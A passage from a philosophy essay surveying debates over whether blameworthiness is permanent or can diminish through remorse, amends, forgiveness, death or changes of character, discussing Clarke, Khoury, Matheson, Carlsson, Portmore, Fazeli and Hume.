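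Matheson supports this by comparing Redeemed Wrongdoer with Unredeemed Wrongdoer, who committed the same kind of theft and did nothing to put it right. If Clarke is right, both merit the same blame for their thefts. But Matheson thinks that people who blame Unredeemed Wrongdoer are saying both that he stole and that he still has the flaw that led him to steal, and the second claim is what makes blame sting. It would hardly sting Redeemed Wrongdoer to hear that she did wrong but has since put it right, and a friend might even say so to stop her blaming herself.

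This test is somewhat unfair, because the remark includes some comfort. Suppose someone who knew all about her redemption said only, "You stole from a woman who trusted you." That might sting a great deal. Matheson could say it stings because it takes her back to the time of the theft, so she briefly mistakes her old self for her present one. But seeing clearly what she did might also hurt her, even if she has no illusions about what she is like now.

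Matheson also asks how people could still hold the theft against her. They can't fittingly demand that she make amends, because she already has. Disappointment that condemns her for falling short of their hopes doesn't fit either, because she has given them good reason to hope again. Nor does distrust, because she is now trustworthy. Matheson doesn't see how indignation could fit her if these milder attitudes don't.

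In his reply, Clarke calls this a forceful challenge. He asks the reader to imagine knowing about the thief's redemption without ever having spoken to her about the theft. You intend to tell her exactly what you think of what she did, if you get the chance, and to tell other interested people who don't know about it. Until you have had some satisfaction, you won't carry on with her as if it had never happened. Clarke thinks that you still hold the theft against her, and that you need not be making a mistake. He thinks the same attitude might not be fitting for the victim, who has forgiven her, because whether an attitude is fitting can depend on how people are related to each other.

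Whether this is convincing depends a good deal on who "you" are. If you are the shop owner's sister, there may well be something to settle between you and the thief, but if you only read about the theft in a newspaper, your plan to tell people about it looks like spite. Clarke needs only one *possible* person whose blame would fit, so an imaginary sister is enough. But her blame seems to fit because she and the thief have something left to resolve, and presumably they could resolve it. The thief would then remain blameworthy forever only in the rather weak sense that there could always be another person with whom the thief hadn't settled things. That possibility also does little to show that *as much* blame fits as before, which the permanence view requires.

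### Guilt after redemption

Some people still feel guilty about something they did as teenagers, long after they have changed and made amends. Howard argues that if such guilt is fitting, so is other people's resentment, and that blameworthiness therefore lasts.

Matheson replies that this guilt may come from how memory works. A person who feels guilty is usually reliving what she did, not just recalling the fact that she did it. While she relives the theft, she may confuse the woman who stole with the woman who is remembering. Her guilt would fit the person she used to be, but she would be wrong to apply it to the person she is now. Matheson thinks this can be an admirable mistake, because keeping her old self in mind may help her complete her amends and stay reformed.

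He adds that a little lingering guilt wouldn't be enough to show that blameworthiness is permanent. It would have to be fitting for her to feel as guilty as it was fitting for her to feel before she redeemed herself, and this is much harder to believe.

But Matheson's explanation has the same form as the one he rejects in Clarke. Clarke says that people stop blaming a redeemed thief for good moral reasons, even though she is still blameworthy. Matheson says that a redeemed thief keeps blaming herself for good moral reasons, even though she is no longer as blameworthy. If both kinds of explanation are available, we can't use people's feelings about her to decide between the two views.

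### Whether there is anything left to forgive

Khoury describes a long-standing puzzle about forgiveness. Only blameworthy people can appropriately be forgiven, but blameworthy people seem to merit blame instead. Clarke uses a version of this puzzle to argue against the terminability view. Remorse, amends and reform give a victim good reason to forgive, but on various versions of the terminability view, they also end blameworthiness. A thief who had done everything to earn forgiveness might then no longer be blameworthy, and so could not appropriately be forgiven.

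Matheson suggests that forgiving someone could mean acknowledging that she has stopped being blameworthy. Clarke replies that if you stop blaming a person because you realise that she isn't to blame, you are correcting an error rather than forgiving her.

Matheson also suggests that once a wrongdoer has redeemed herself, forgiveness might end her blameworthiness. Clarke accepts that a victim can release a wrongdoer from certain obligations, but he doubts that a victim can make it unfitting for anyone else ever to blame her again. The suggestion also faces a problem when a wrong has several victims, since it would seem that only the last to forgive could have this power.

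This is a good objection to the idea that reform removes blameworthiness *completely* before anyone forgives, but a weaker one to the idea that reform reduces it. If the tempted thief is half as blameworthy as he was, his employer still has something to forgive. Someone who steals at twenty and is a wholly different person at eighty may have waited too long to be forgiven, though his victim could still welcome him back.

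### Blaming the dead

Clarke's main argument against Khoury and Matheson concerns the dead. He assumes that death is annihilation, so dead people have no beliefs, desires or feelings. If blaming someone meant attributing a present bad attitude to them, people who blame the dead would always be wrong about them. But people who blame past villains aren't always wrong about them, and they don't imagine that those villains still have bad attitudes. Clarke concludes that blaming someone doesn't mean attributing a present bad attitude to them.

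Khoury and Matheson had anticipated the problem. They said that it will always be true that Hitler in early 1945 is blameworthy, but that nobody today fits the description "Hitler in 2018", just as nobody fits "the present king of France". Clarke thinks they are wrong to treat a stage of a person's life as blameworthy, because only persons can be blameworthy. He also thinks they have explained only how people can *judge* that Hitler was blameworthy, which isn't the same as blaming him.

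People say many things about the dead in the present tense. Hitler *is* the subject of numerous biographies, for example, although he no longer exists. Clarke thinks Hitler is blameworthy in the same straightforward way, because of what he did while alive. In his later paper, Clarke says much the same about Mao and the deaths that resulted from the Great Leap Forward. He adds that anyone who denies that Hitler is blameworthy makes a moral mistake.

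Matheson replies that people can accept the terminability view without thinking that death ends blameworthiness. They might hold, for instance, that a wrongdoer stays blameworthy until someone forgives him, even if that happens after he dies. Matheson also replies that people who blame the dead are thinking back to them as they were, just as someone might admire a dead friend's dancing without supposing that he can still dance. Carlsson similarly says that fond feelings for the dead seem to be feelings for the person who once was.

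Clarke finds it hard to see the difference between blaming Hitler and blaming the Hitler of the past. The Hitler of the past was simply Hitler, just as Hitler in Berlin was. If it is now fitting to blame him, then he is now blameworthy.

This causes more trouble for Matheson than he seems to notice, because he allows people to think back in the same way about the living. He says we can always think back to Redeemed Wrongdoer when she stole and fittingly blame her as she was then. But the woman who stole is the same person as the woman who redeemed herself, and Clarke's thesis requires only that some possible blame of her for the theft would be fitting. To avoid conceding that thesis, Matheson has to insist that blame can be directed at a person *as she was at a certain time*, and that such blame doesn't count against her as she is now. Some people do seem to think about their parents this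 way, blaming them for what happened in childhood but not for how they are today.

Carlsson instead proposes that a dead person's blameworthiness stays at the level it had reached when he died. On his view, that level depends on how much guilt the person still deserved to feel. Khoury and Matheson could try something similar with the bad attitudes the person still had at death. On either version, someone who died before he had a chance to change would remain blameworthy forever, while someone who did worse but lived longer might not. Carlsson accepts this as a matter of moral luck and thinks it helps explain why deathbed repentance seems so urgent.

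Fazeli, who ties blameworthiness to deserved harm, thinks people have interests that outlast them. On this view, others can still harm a wrongdoer after he dies, which can make him less blameworthy.

Clarke's argument seems to refute the simple claim that blame always attributes a bad attitude the person has when blamed, but it doesn't show that later changes are irrelevant. Suppose two slave traders died on the same day in 1800. One never regretted anything, and the other spent his last thirty years trying to end the trade. Many people would blame the unrepentant man more, although neither has any attitudes now. Carlsson counts his account's ability to explain this in its favour. Clarke has to say that both men are equally blameworthy for their trading, and that people have other reasons to go easier on the one who repented.

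### A history or a present condition

Matheson describes the disagreement as one about what blame represents. In his terms, people who believe blameworthiness is permanent think that blame involves only a *historical* evaluation of whether someone has done wrong at any point in their life so far. He thinks it also involves a *present* evaluation, which depends on what is true of the person now.

Clarke doesn't accept this description of his view. He agrees that blame evaluates someone as blameworthy now, but he thinks only the past can make this evaluation correct, just as only the past can make someone a native of Leeds. Whether someone is a debtor, however, depends both on what he did and on what he has done about it since, and the same might be true of whether he is blameworthy.

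The question is whether anything that happens after an act can make it less accurate to blame someone for it. Examples like Redeemed Wrongdoer won't answer this, because she gives people so many other reasons to stop blaming her. A better example would remove those reasons. The blame would have to be private and harmless, and the person blaming would need to have every right to blame and not have been angry for years already. If blame still seemed *mistaken*, and not just unkind, that would be evidence against Clarke.

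Suppose the shop owner has resented her thief for ten years and learns today that he became an honest man five years ago. If resenting him means attributing a present flaw to him, she has been wrong about him for five years, even if she had no way of knowing. If it means attributing only a past wrong, she was right all along, though she now has a reason to stop resenting him. People who discover that they have been blaming an innocent man often feel they owe him an apology. The owner might well feel this if she had spent those five years warning other employers about the thief, but she seems less likely to feel it about her private resentment. This suggests that Clarke may be closer to the truth about resentment, and Khoury and Matheson about distrust. But this is a guess about how people would react, and it would be worth testing.

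Philosophers also have a more general method for working out what an emotion represents. As Carlsson explains it, following Portmore, they look at what usually causes the emotion, what weakens it, how it feels, and what it makes people notice and want to do, then seek the interpretation that makes best sense of all this. But both sides expect blame to weaken when a wrongdoer changes. To settle the dispute, the method would have to distinguish information that corrects blame, such as an excuse, from information that merely softens it.

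Clarke and Rawling argue in *True Blame* that two instances of a blaming emotion can represent the same things but differ in size, so that one is proportionate and the other is an overreaction. If they are right, blame needs more than accurate representation to be fitting. Even if blame represents only what someone did in the past, a smaller amount of it could fit him after he has changed. Clarke would need a separate argument to rule this out.

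Carlsson appeals instead to what the idea of blameworthiness is for. He argues that if Clarke is right, knowing that someone is blameworthy is a much weaker guide to how to treat him than we usually assume. This objection has force but isn't decisive, because Clarke can reply that it is still worth knowing who did what without an excuse, and that people need other information about someone before they decide how to treat him.

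In *Still Guilty*, Clarke considered whether proper atonement could end a person's blameworthiness, and admitted that if it could, his argument from guilt must be mistaken. People who died before atoning would still be blameworthy, since they could no longer atone. But to end blameworthiness, atonement would have to remove every reason that makes blame fitting, not just give people good reasons to stop blaming, and Clarke didn't think that anyone had yet explained how it could.

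## The view that remorse and amends reduce blameworthiness

Carlsson argues that blameworthiness can diminish, using a pair of wrongdoers like this one. Two men commit the same theft, with the same knowledge, control and indifference to the owner. One is pained for months by what he did, and the other never thinks about it again. The men were equally blameworthy when they stole, but Carlsson thinks the one who has felt guilty is now less so.

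The permanence view implies that they are still equally blameworthy. Khoury and Matheson could say that the man's guilt is a sign that his character has improved. But Carlsson thinks the guilt matters in itself. If Carlsson is right, a wrongdoer's guilt about his act can make him less blameworthy for it, whatever he is like now.

### Deserving to feel guilty

Carlsson proposes that to be blameworthy for something is to deserve to feel guilty for it, which is painful. On this view, a thief who has felt all the guilt he deserved is no longer blameworthy, and one who has felt only some of it is less blameworthy than he was. Suppose, for illustration, that a thief deserves 10 units of guilt and has felt 6. He still deserves 4, so his blameworthiness has fallen from 10 to 4.

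When a person deserves something, his getting it is in one respect good in itself, as a matter of justice. So to say that he deserves guilt is to say more than that guilt would fit what he did. Portmore illustrates the difference in *A Comprehensive Account of Blame* with an airline whose passengers are very satisfied. The airline merits a five-star rating because the rating would be accurate, but its getting the rating is good only because it helps people choose a flight.

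This helps to explain why blameworthiness could end. A person can receive everything he deserves, whereas an evaluation, such as a five-star rating, stays accurate however often it is repeated. A drawback of the view is that someone who thinks nobody ever deserves to suffer, even from his own conscience, would have to conclude that nobody is ever blameworthy.

Portmore reaches a similar result by way of what blame represents. On his account, to blame someone is to feel disapproval of him, or disappointment in him, because one represents him in the following ways:

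- He did a certain thing.
- He violated a legitimate demand by doing it.
- He has not suffered all the guilt, regret and remorse that he deserves to suffer for it.

The first two of these stay true forever, but the last can become false. Once the thief has felt all the guilt he deserves, anyone who still blames him misrepresents him. So something that happens after an act can make blame for it inaccurate. Clarke notes that several other accounts have much the same consequence. One is Gideon Rosen's, on which resentment contains the thought that the wrongdoer deserves to suffer.

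As it stands, the last condition better explains how blameworthiness ends than how it diminishes. A thief who has felt 9 of the 10 units of guilt he deserves has not felt all of it, so blaming him is still accurate. Portmore adds that blame is more intense the more guilt it represents a person as deserving. If this means guilt the person has yet to feel, then only mild blame now fits the thief.

Few people who are angry with a thief consciously think about how much guilt he has left to feel. Portmore replies that an emotion can represent something without conscious thought, as when a walker jumps away from something slithering underfoot before thinking that it is dangerous. Blame can even go against what a person believes. Portmore's wife once woke up resenting him because she had dreamt that he cheated on her. She knew he hadn't, but it still seemed to her that he deserved to suffer for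 it.

Clarke doubts that an emotion could represent anything so complicated without concepts that young children lack, yet young children can blame people. He allows that someone might see a thing as green without having the concept of green. But nobody could see it as a green leaf attached to a maple more than sixty feet tall without some fairly sophisticated concepts.

This worry is less of a problem for Carlsson because he defines blameworthiness by the guilt a person deserves, not by what other people's blame represents. But he has to explain why the shop owner's resentment should depend on how much guilt the thief has felt. Portmore can already explain this, because he includes the thief's guilt in what the shop owner's resentment represents.

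### Making amends

On Carlsson's view, a thief could stop being blameworthy while the shop owner is still £2,000 short. Hannah Tierney, whose account Fazeli discusses, thinks a wrongdoer stays blameworthy until he has met his duties to repair what he did. She understands blame as a demand that he meet those duties, so there is nothing left to demand once he has.

In Tierney's main example, Jackie agrees to look after her friend Edie's houseplants but never bothers to read the instructions, and waters them so often that they start to die. Before Edie gets home, Jackie has felt exactly as much guilt as she deserved and has become a more attentive person. She tells Edie all this, and Edie blames her anyway. Tierney thinks Edie's blame is fitting and that it would be bizarre for Jackie to object.

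This seems right, and it counts against the view that guilt or reform is enough by itself. Carlsson could reply that a wrongdoer hasn't felt all the guilt she deserves until she has faced the person she wronged. That reply is plausible when the wrong involves a friend's houseplants, but less so when it is a theft from a large company.

Tierney counts expressions of remorse and moral improvement among the duties of repair, so a rich thief can't clear himself with money alone. Her view has more trouble with people who can't repair what they did. She accepts that a wrongdoer whose victim has died will always be at least somewhat blameworthy, because he couldn't make amends to the victim, and she calls this unfortunate but not counterintuitive. Suppose, though, that two thieves are equally sorry, but only one can ever repay what he stole. It seems unfair to conclude that the other is more to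 blame for his theft. A defender of Tierney could say that the poorer thief's duty is only to pay what he can, but it would then be less clear why a victim's death makes a difference.

### Whether guilt pays a debt

Clarke compares these views with what he calls a Debt Model, on which a wrongdoer owes a certain amount of suffering and is blameworthy to the extent that he hasn't yet suffered it. He suspects that few philosophers would accept the model stated so bluntly. But he points out that blameworthiness would rise and fall in the same way on Carlsson's and Portmore's views, and for the same reason.

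Clarke thinks this confuses a verdict with a sentence, and that blameworthiness is more like the verdict. People do speak of criminals paying their debts, but the debt a criminal can finish paying is the sentence. For example, the judge who sentenced a man to death for murdering nine people at a church in Charleston said that he would "pay for his crimes with his life".

The resemblance to a debt isn't much of an objection by itself, because people stop deserving many things once they have received them. A nurse who has worked a double shift deserves a rest until she has had one, although she hasn't lent anyone anything. Guilt also differs from payment. Another person can pay a thief's debts but can't feel guilty on his behalf. The thief also can't feel guilty in advance and then take the money with a clear conscience, because the guilt he deserves to feel is a painful recognition of something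 he has already done.

The underlying disagreement is over whether being blameworthy involves deserving to suffer. Clarke thinks blame can fit someone who deserves no further suffering. He can also explain the case of the two equal thieves without giving up the view that blameworthiness is permanent. If Megan's neighbour had felt guilty on the evening he shouted at her, he would have reason to feel less guilty thirty years later, just as she has reason to resent him less. Clarke thinks neither change would make him less blameworthy.

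A defender of Carlsson could say the two cases differ because Megan's resentment may never affect her neighbour, while the neighbour's guilt gives him some of what he deserves. But this argument will persuade only people who already think he deserves to suffer.

### Why praise does not run out

Clarke also asks why, if guilt can use up blameworthiness, pride and enjoyment can't use up praiseworthiness. Harriet Tubman helped many enslaved people escape before the American Civil War. People can fittingly praise her for this forever, however much she enjoyed being praised while she was alive.

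Portmore suggests in a footnote that the positive counterpart of blame, which may be gratitude, represents someone as not having felt all the pride she deserves to feel. On this view, if Tubman was proud enough of herself, this response no longer fits her. Clarke says that this is surely mistaken, and it is hard to disagree.

A better reply doesn't need the footnote. Clarke himself points out that crediting someone with a good deed she never did is merely gratuitous, while blaming her for a wrong she never did is an injustice to her. He applies this to attitudes as well as to what people say. So a person has a complaint if others blame her more than she deserves, but not if they give her too much credit. If blame needs this special justification, it would make sense for a person's suffering to limit how much others may blame her, and praise would need no similar limit.

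This reply fits Carlsson's view, since he already ties blameworthiness to desert. It shows that blame and praise could differ in this way, but not that guilt reduces the blame someone deserves.

### The paradox of forgiveness

A victim who forgives a remorseful thief seems to respond well to what he has become, or to what he has done about the theft. But it is surprisingly hard to say how forgiving could be a fitting response to anyone. Khoury sets out the problem like this:

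1. Only a blameworthy person can appropriately be forgiven.
2. It is appropriate to blame a blameworthy person, not to forgive him.
3. So the only people whom anyone can appropriately forgive are people whom it is not appropriate to forgive.

The first premise seems true because someone who had a good excuse has nothing to be forgiven for. The second seems true because a victim who doesn't condemn a wrong that deserves condemnation risks condoning it. Aurel Kolnai, who first posed the problem in the 1970s, expressed it as the claim that forgiveness is "either unjustified or pointless".

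Some philosophers have tried to solve the paradox by appealing to repentance. Jeffrie Murphy says that a wrongdoer who repents no longer endorses his act and joins his victim in condemning it, so she can forgive him because of what he is now. Leo Zaibert complains that this gives repentance a "quasi-magical" power without explaining it. Brandon Warmke and Michael McKenna doubt that it has this power. They say Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, would still be blameworthy even if he had apologised and had a change of heart immediately afterwards.

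Khoury argues that the paradox uses "blameworthy" in two senses. A person must have been blameworthy to be a candidate for forgiveness, but he merits blame today only if he is still blameworthy. The paradox's conclusion therefore doesn't follow, because someone who was blameworthy may now be less so, or not at all. Repentance can reduce blameworthiness without magic if repenting consists in breaking the psychological connections on which, in Khoury's view, blameworthiness depends.

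Khoury illustrates this with a victim who blames a wrongdoer at full strength for years while he gradually becomes less blameworthy. When the wrongdoer finally apologises, she accepts that he has changed and stops blaming him. Khoury considers this a paradigm case of fitting forgiveness. People can't see one another's characters directly, so an apology gives the victim an occasion to update her judgment. If the wrongdoer has only partly changed, partial forgiveness is fitting.

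Khoury concludes that a victim isn't free to refuse forgiveness if she knows that the wrongdoer is no longer blameworthy, because she would be misrepresenting him. Many philosophers disagree and think that a victim is always free to refuse. Khoury also thinks that nothing is unforgivable in principle, because even for a terrible act, no blame is left if none of the relevant connections survive.

But the victim's response in his example doesn't look much like forgiveness. Suppose the shop owner discovers that the thief paid £2,000 into her account a year ago. She then corrects her books rather than forgiving the debt. Khoury allows that some readers may want another word for what he describes. He also allows that a victim may give a different kind of forgiveness to someone she could still fittingly blame, but he doesn't try to explain it.

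His solution also doesn't show that remorse reduces blameworthiness, since he attributes the reduction to a change in the wrongdoer's motives, and remorse matters only as part of that change. However, the distinction between having been blameworthy and being blameworthy doesn't depend on his theory. Carlsson could also say that the thief *was* blameworthy and has since felt the guilt he deserved. So the paradox is a reason to think that blameworthiness can diminish, but not that it does so through a change of character rather than through guilt.

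Pamela Hieronymi's solution, which Carlsson considers, depends on neither. She thinks a sincere apology removes the implication that it was acceptable to treat the victim that way. The victim can then stop resenting the wrongdoer while still believing that the act was wrong, that he was to blame for it, and that nobody should treat her like that.

### Mercy and lighter sentences

Other philosophers think that a forgiven wrongdoer is just as blameworthy as before, and that forgiveness changes only how other people should treat him. R. Jay Wallace holds that it remains fitting to resent a wrongdoer who has apologised, though a victim may have other reasons to control her resentment. Dana Nelkin thinks that a victim who forgives a wrongdoer releases him from a special obligation he has to her because of the wrong. Clarke, of Florida State University, agrees that culpability is unaffected, and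 writes in an article that "the person who is forgiven remains blameworthy."

An attraction of the view that remorse doesn't reduce blameworthiness is that forgiveness can still be a gift. The thief can hope for it, but the owner isn't misjudging him if she refuses. Mercy is similar, since it usually means treating someone less harshly than he deserves. If remorse reduced what the thief deserves, going easier on him would be just rather than merciful.

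Outsiders can't easily tell which of these is happening, even when a legal system has written down its reasons. The US federal sentencing guidelines assign each offence a level, which a judge uses with the defendant's criminal record to find a recommended range of sentences. In the 2024 edition, section 3E1.1 takes two levels off for a defendant who "clearly demonstrates acceptance of responsibility for his offense". If his level was at least 16 before this reduction and he tells the prosecution early enough that he will plead guilty, the prosecution can ask the judge to take off a third level. For someone with little or no criminal record whose offence is at level 20, losing three levels lowers the range from 33–41 months to 24–30.

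Some of the factors that a judge may consider do look like repentance or reform, such as giving up crime voluntarily, paying the victim back before conviction, and going into treatment. But the third level rewards a defendant for saving the government from preparing for a trial, which has nothing to do with how much he is to blame. And a defendant who denies the facts at trial, loses, and only then expresses remorse will not normally get the reduction, even if he is sincere. The waiting thief, who is patient and good at pleasing people in authority, would probably get all three levels.

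So a lighter sentence under this rule doesn't imply that the defendant is less culpable. The judge might think he deserves less punishment or is less likely to reoffend, or the reduction might simply be a reward for his plea. Even if he deserves less punishment, he is less blameworthy only if being blameworthy consists in deserving to suffer or lose something.

### The Moral Harm Account

Fazeli argues for a claim of this kind in *The Boundaries of Blameworthiness*, his 2026 Gothenburg doctoral thesis. On his Moral Harm Account, someone is blameworthy for a wrong if and only if he deserves *moral harm* for it. Harm includes any setback to a person's interests, even one he never discovers. It counts as moral harm when someone inflicts it on him because he deserves it for what he did. A wrongdoer becomes less blameworthy as he receives the harm he deserves, and he is no longer blameworthy once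 he has received all of it.

In one of Fazeli's examples, a man gives a friend bad financial advice, and the friend loses much of his savings. The adviser feels no guilt, makes no amends and goes on giving bad advice. But he cares a lot about his reputation, and the friend damages it by telling people how unreliable he is. Fazeli thinks this makes the adviser less blameworthy. He finds it counterintuitive that this adviser could be as much to blame as one who did the same thing and whose reputation is still intact.

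The Moral Harm Account has an advantage over Carlsson's view in the case of people who can't feel guilt. Fazeli argues that nobody can deserve to feel what he can't feel, so on Carlsson's view a person without a conscience would never be blameworthy. On the Moral Harm Account, such a person could still deserve to lose a friend he has treated badly. Carlsson could reply that people sometimes deserve what they can't have. He would then have to accept that a person without a conscience stays fully blameworthy for everything he does, which may not be a bad result.

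The comparison between the two advisers is less convincing than it looks. The one who has lost his reputation does seem to deserve less *further* harm, but he is still pleased with himself, and his friend could reasonably resent him as much as ever. Clarke's distinction between the verdict and the sentence seems to fit his case better than the remorseful thief's.

Guilt raises another difficulty for Fazeli, who wants to count it as one way a wrongdoer can receive the harm he deserves. He defines moral harm as harm that someone inflicts with a retributive intention, but people don't usually feel guilty on purpose. As Clarke points out, a person can suffer from guilt without having done anything to punish himself. If the definition is strict, months of sincere remorse might leave a thief exactly as blameworthy as before, while damaging gossip about him would make him less blameworthy. Fazeli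 could relax the definition for guilt, but he would then need to say why other suffering that nobody inflicts, such as the injured thief's from his accident, doesn't count too.

### Full remorse without change

The case of the worker who lost his temper with the shop owner and grabbed a handful of notes from the till can help test these views. Suppose he is horrified by what he did. He feels all the guilt he deserves, apologises, returns the money, resolves never to do it again and sees a counsellor for a year. Yet when he is angry, he is still as violent and contemptuous of other people as before. Fazeli thinks that people can be sincerely sorry and willing to change but unable to do so, though one might suspect that such remorse can't be complete.

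On Carlsson's view, this man is no longer blameworthy for taking the notes. On Khoury and Matheson's view, he is about as blameworthy as before, because he still has the states that moved him to take them. Khoury would presumably add that he hasn't genuinely repented, since he hasn't broken any of the connections that matter. This seems harsh, because it makes the genuineness of a man's repentance depend on whether his efforts to change succeed, which may be partly a matter of luck.

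Carlsson's view seems to fit this case better. The owner would be unwise to let the man near the till again, but she could distrust him without still resenting him for what he did that afternoon. She might naturally say that she knows how sorry he is and doesn't hold it against him. Clarke could explain this as kindness towards a man who is as blameworthy as ever, and the example doesn't rule that out, but it does suggest that any effect remorse has on blame doesn't depend only on its being a sign of a better character.

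Suppose that he does the same thing every few months, each time with full remorse and full repayment. Carlsson's view implies that between outbursts he isn't blameworthy for any of the thefts. By the fifth theft, few shop owners would agree. Carlsson could say that the later thefts deserve more guilt, because by then the man knows what his temper leads to and should have stayed away from tills. That explains why the owner blames him more for the latest theft, but not why she may start to resent the first one again, although he felt all the guilt he deserved for it long ago. She might be making a mistake. But she might have stopped resenting him partly because he had resolved never to do it again, and if so, his guilt was only part of what changed her mind.

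## Whether it matters how the character changed

The man who grabbed a handful of notes in a temper saw a counsellor for a year and was no less violent afterwards. Suppose his doctor had then prescribed a drug, and his temper had gone within a month. It would be odd to tell him that the change doesn't count because a drug caused it, but it would also be odd if someone who wasn't sorry at all could make himself less blameworthy by taking the same drug.

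### Four routes to the same character

Suppose four people each stole £2,000 at twenty-five because they wanted the money and didn't care whose it was. At fifty they all have the same honest character. They no longer want other people's money, and they would be troubled to find they had taken any.

- Rose was ashamed of the theft and spent years trying to become a better person.
- Arthur just grew older. His greed wore off, and he gradually came to care about other people's property.
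- Ivan hit his head in a car accident and woke up with different desires and concerns. (Real head injuries are rarely this tidy.)
- Peter took a pill that changed him in the same way.

On Clarke's view, how a person's character changed makes no difference, because no change of character makes anyone less blameworthy. Hume, Khoury and Matheson also have no reason to treat the four differently, since all four have lost the same greed.

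Carlsson disagrees. He thinks a wrongdoer would still be blameworthy if the flaw behind the wrong disappeared by accident. On his view, Ivan is as much to blame as ever, and so are Arthur and Peter if they have never felt guilty. Rose is less to blame because of the guilt she felt as she changed. On Fazeli's account, it could also matter who gave Peter the pill. The treatment might be part of the harm he deserved if a court forced it on him as retribution, but not if he took it at home for his own reasons.

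However, the difference between Rose and the others may not last. If Arthur, Ivan and Peter now care about other people's property, they will mind having stolen once someone reminds them of it. They will then start to feel the guilt that Carlsson thinks they deserve, and by sixty they may be no more blameworthy than Rose, even on his view. So these cases are a poor test of whether losing an old motive matters in itself. A better test would be a case in which someone loses the motive without becoming a better person.

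### A pill that replaces one vice with another

Clarke gives a case like this in a footnote. A serial rapist takes a pill, foreseeing that it will turn him into a serial murderer who is thoroughly committed to respecting other people's wishes about sex. Clarke thinks Khoury and Matheson's view seems to imply that the man would escape responsibility for his rapes. He credits Carlsson with a similar objection, in which someone who knows Khoury and Matheson's theory takes a pill to remove the flaw behind his wrong. He does this so that blaming him will no longer be fitting, not to become a better person.

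The objection runs roughly like this:

1. If a person stays blameworthy for an act only while the motives behind it survive, he stops being blameworthy for it once they have all gone.
2. The pill removes every motive behind the rapes.
3. So after taking it, the man isn't blameworthy for the rapes.
4. But he clearly is.

Leon, the conquistador, also loses all his old motives, but he becomes a saint. Readers who want to let him off may be responding to how good he is now rather than to that loss. Clarke's man has lost the motives behind his rapes just as completely, and hardly anyone would want to let him off. This is a problem for any view on which responsibility depends only on whether the old motives survive, because it can't distinguish a man who has improved from one who has exchanged one vice for another.

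The man's ability to clear himself on purpose, and so easily, is part of what seems outrageous, but the objection doesn't depend on it. If an enemy had slipped the pill into his drink, he wouldn't have planned the change, and the people he raped would still seem to have every reason to resent him for what he did to them.

If he took the pill knowing what it would do, he is also to blame for taking it, and probably for the murders. Hume, in discussing whether God is to blame for human crimes, compares a man who sets off an explosive mine and is answerable for what follows "whether the train [trail of gunpowder] he employed be long or short". But telling a woman he raped that he is now to blame for the murders instead would not answer her complaint, which is about the rape.

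### Replies to the pill objection

Khoury and Matheson could reply that step 2 describes the man's motives too narrowly. He raped people partly because he didn't care what they wanted or how much he hurt them. A man who murders people presumably still doesn't care about these things, except where sex is concerned. On this wider description, much of what led him to rape people remains, so he is still to blame for the rapes.

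This is a good reply to the case as Clarke tells it, but we can change it. Suppose the pill also removes the man's callousness, and he now kills because he believes God has commanded it. He pities his victims and would stop if he thought God allowed it. None of his present motives comes from his old ones, so even on the wider description he is no longer to blame for the rapes.

If his whole psychology counts, he might still be blameworthy, since he would still have his memories and his sense of humour. But these seem as irrelevant to the rapes as a thief's taste in music is to his theft. Counting more traits also makes reform harder. A thief who became scrupulous about property might still be inconsiderate enough in other ways to remain blameworthy for stealing.

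Another reply is that losing the old motives reduces blameworthiness only if the person also disowns what he did. Clarke's man hasn't disowned anything before he takes the pill. Afterwards he is thoroughly committed to respecting other people's wishes about sex, so he would presumably condemn the rapes as strongly as anyone. If disowning the act afterwards is enough, the pill would make him meet this condition too.

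The condition would therefore have to be that disowning the act *led to* the change. This gives the right result for Clarke's man, and also for the man with the violent temper, who took a drug because he was horrified by what he had done. The drug was a means of acting on his remorse, much as counselling was. So a person's reason for taking a pill seems to matter, rather than the fact that a pill caused the change.

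But this condition also means that neither Arthur nor Ivan becomes less blameworthy by changing his character. The same is true of Leon, whose change is described without any mention of remorse. Khoury and Matheson would have to give up their main example, and their view would be much closer to Carlsson's.

They could instead accept that the man is no longer to blame for the rapes and try to explain why this sounds so bad. In real life, nobody could be sure that the pill had worked, so the people he raped, like the survivor of Leon's massacre, could reasonably go on blaming him. This may explain some of our resistance, but in the example the pill did work, and many people will still think he is to blame.

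The objection therefore seems to show that losing the old motives isn't enough to end blameworthiness, but not that losing them makes no difference or that blameworthiness is permanent. Someone could still hold that blameworthiness diminishes when better motives replace a person's old ones, whatever caused the change.

### Hume on characters nobody chose

Hume thought that character comes mostly from outside, so a change of character that came from outside would not have seemed strange to him. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he listed bodily condition, age, sex, occupation, climate, religion, government and education among the causes of character. He wrote that the constitution of a person's mind "no more depends on our choice, than that of our body".

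Critics object that virtue and vice would then be matters of luck, and no more a moral concern than being beautiful or ugly. Hume answers that people can tell a kind character from a cruel one without knowing how anyone came by it. Moral sentiments are responses to the qualities people have, so people need not withdraw those sentiments when they learn that someone didn't choose his qualities. Hume even counts intelligence and wit among the virtues, although people can do very little to acquire them.

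This seems to support Peter. He didn't choose to be greedy, but his greed still counted against him. It would be unfair to add that his honesty can't count in his favour because he didn't earn it. On Hume's view, a change that comes entirely from outside is as real as any other. (This would also apply to retraining an AI model, if a model can have a character at all.)

Peter and Rose also differ less than they seem to. Hume accepted that people can improve themselves a little through self-criticism, but he thought a man must already be "tolerably virtuous" before he will try. Rose was lucky to have enough good in her at twenty-five to be ashamed of the theft, and Peter may not have had that luck.

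But Carlsson can agree with all of this, including that Peter is now honest and that people should trust and admire him for it. He denies only that becoming honest makes Peter feel any of the guilt he deserves for the theft. Hume's argument shows that people should judge Peter's *character* without asking where it came from. That supports blaming him less for the *theft* only if blame for an act is really a judgment of the person's present character, which is the disputed part of Hume's theory.

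Hume's theory also has trouble with Clarke's case. If the principles behind the rapes are gone, the rapes no longer prove anything bad about the man as he is now. Hume could say that people would still hate him, because a murderous character is at least as painful to contemplate as a rapist's. But they would hate him for what makes him kill rather than for the rapes.

### The capacities a person needs

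For Hume, having pleasant or painful qualities of mind makes someone an object of moral sentiment. Russell objects that this would make very young children and people with severe mental illness fully accountable. Animals can have such qualities too, and Hume says only that people's lack of moral sentiments towards animals is an ultimate fact about people. Hume's account of freedom doesn't answer the objection, since a toddler can also act on his own desires without anyone stopping him.

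Russell thinks Hume needed to say which capacities make a person a fitting object of praise or blame. Russell's own sketch includes the ability to value other people's interests, put one's desires and intentions into words, reflect on one's character, and change it in light of that reflection. People acquire these capacities gradually and need language for them.

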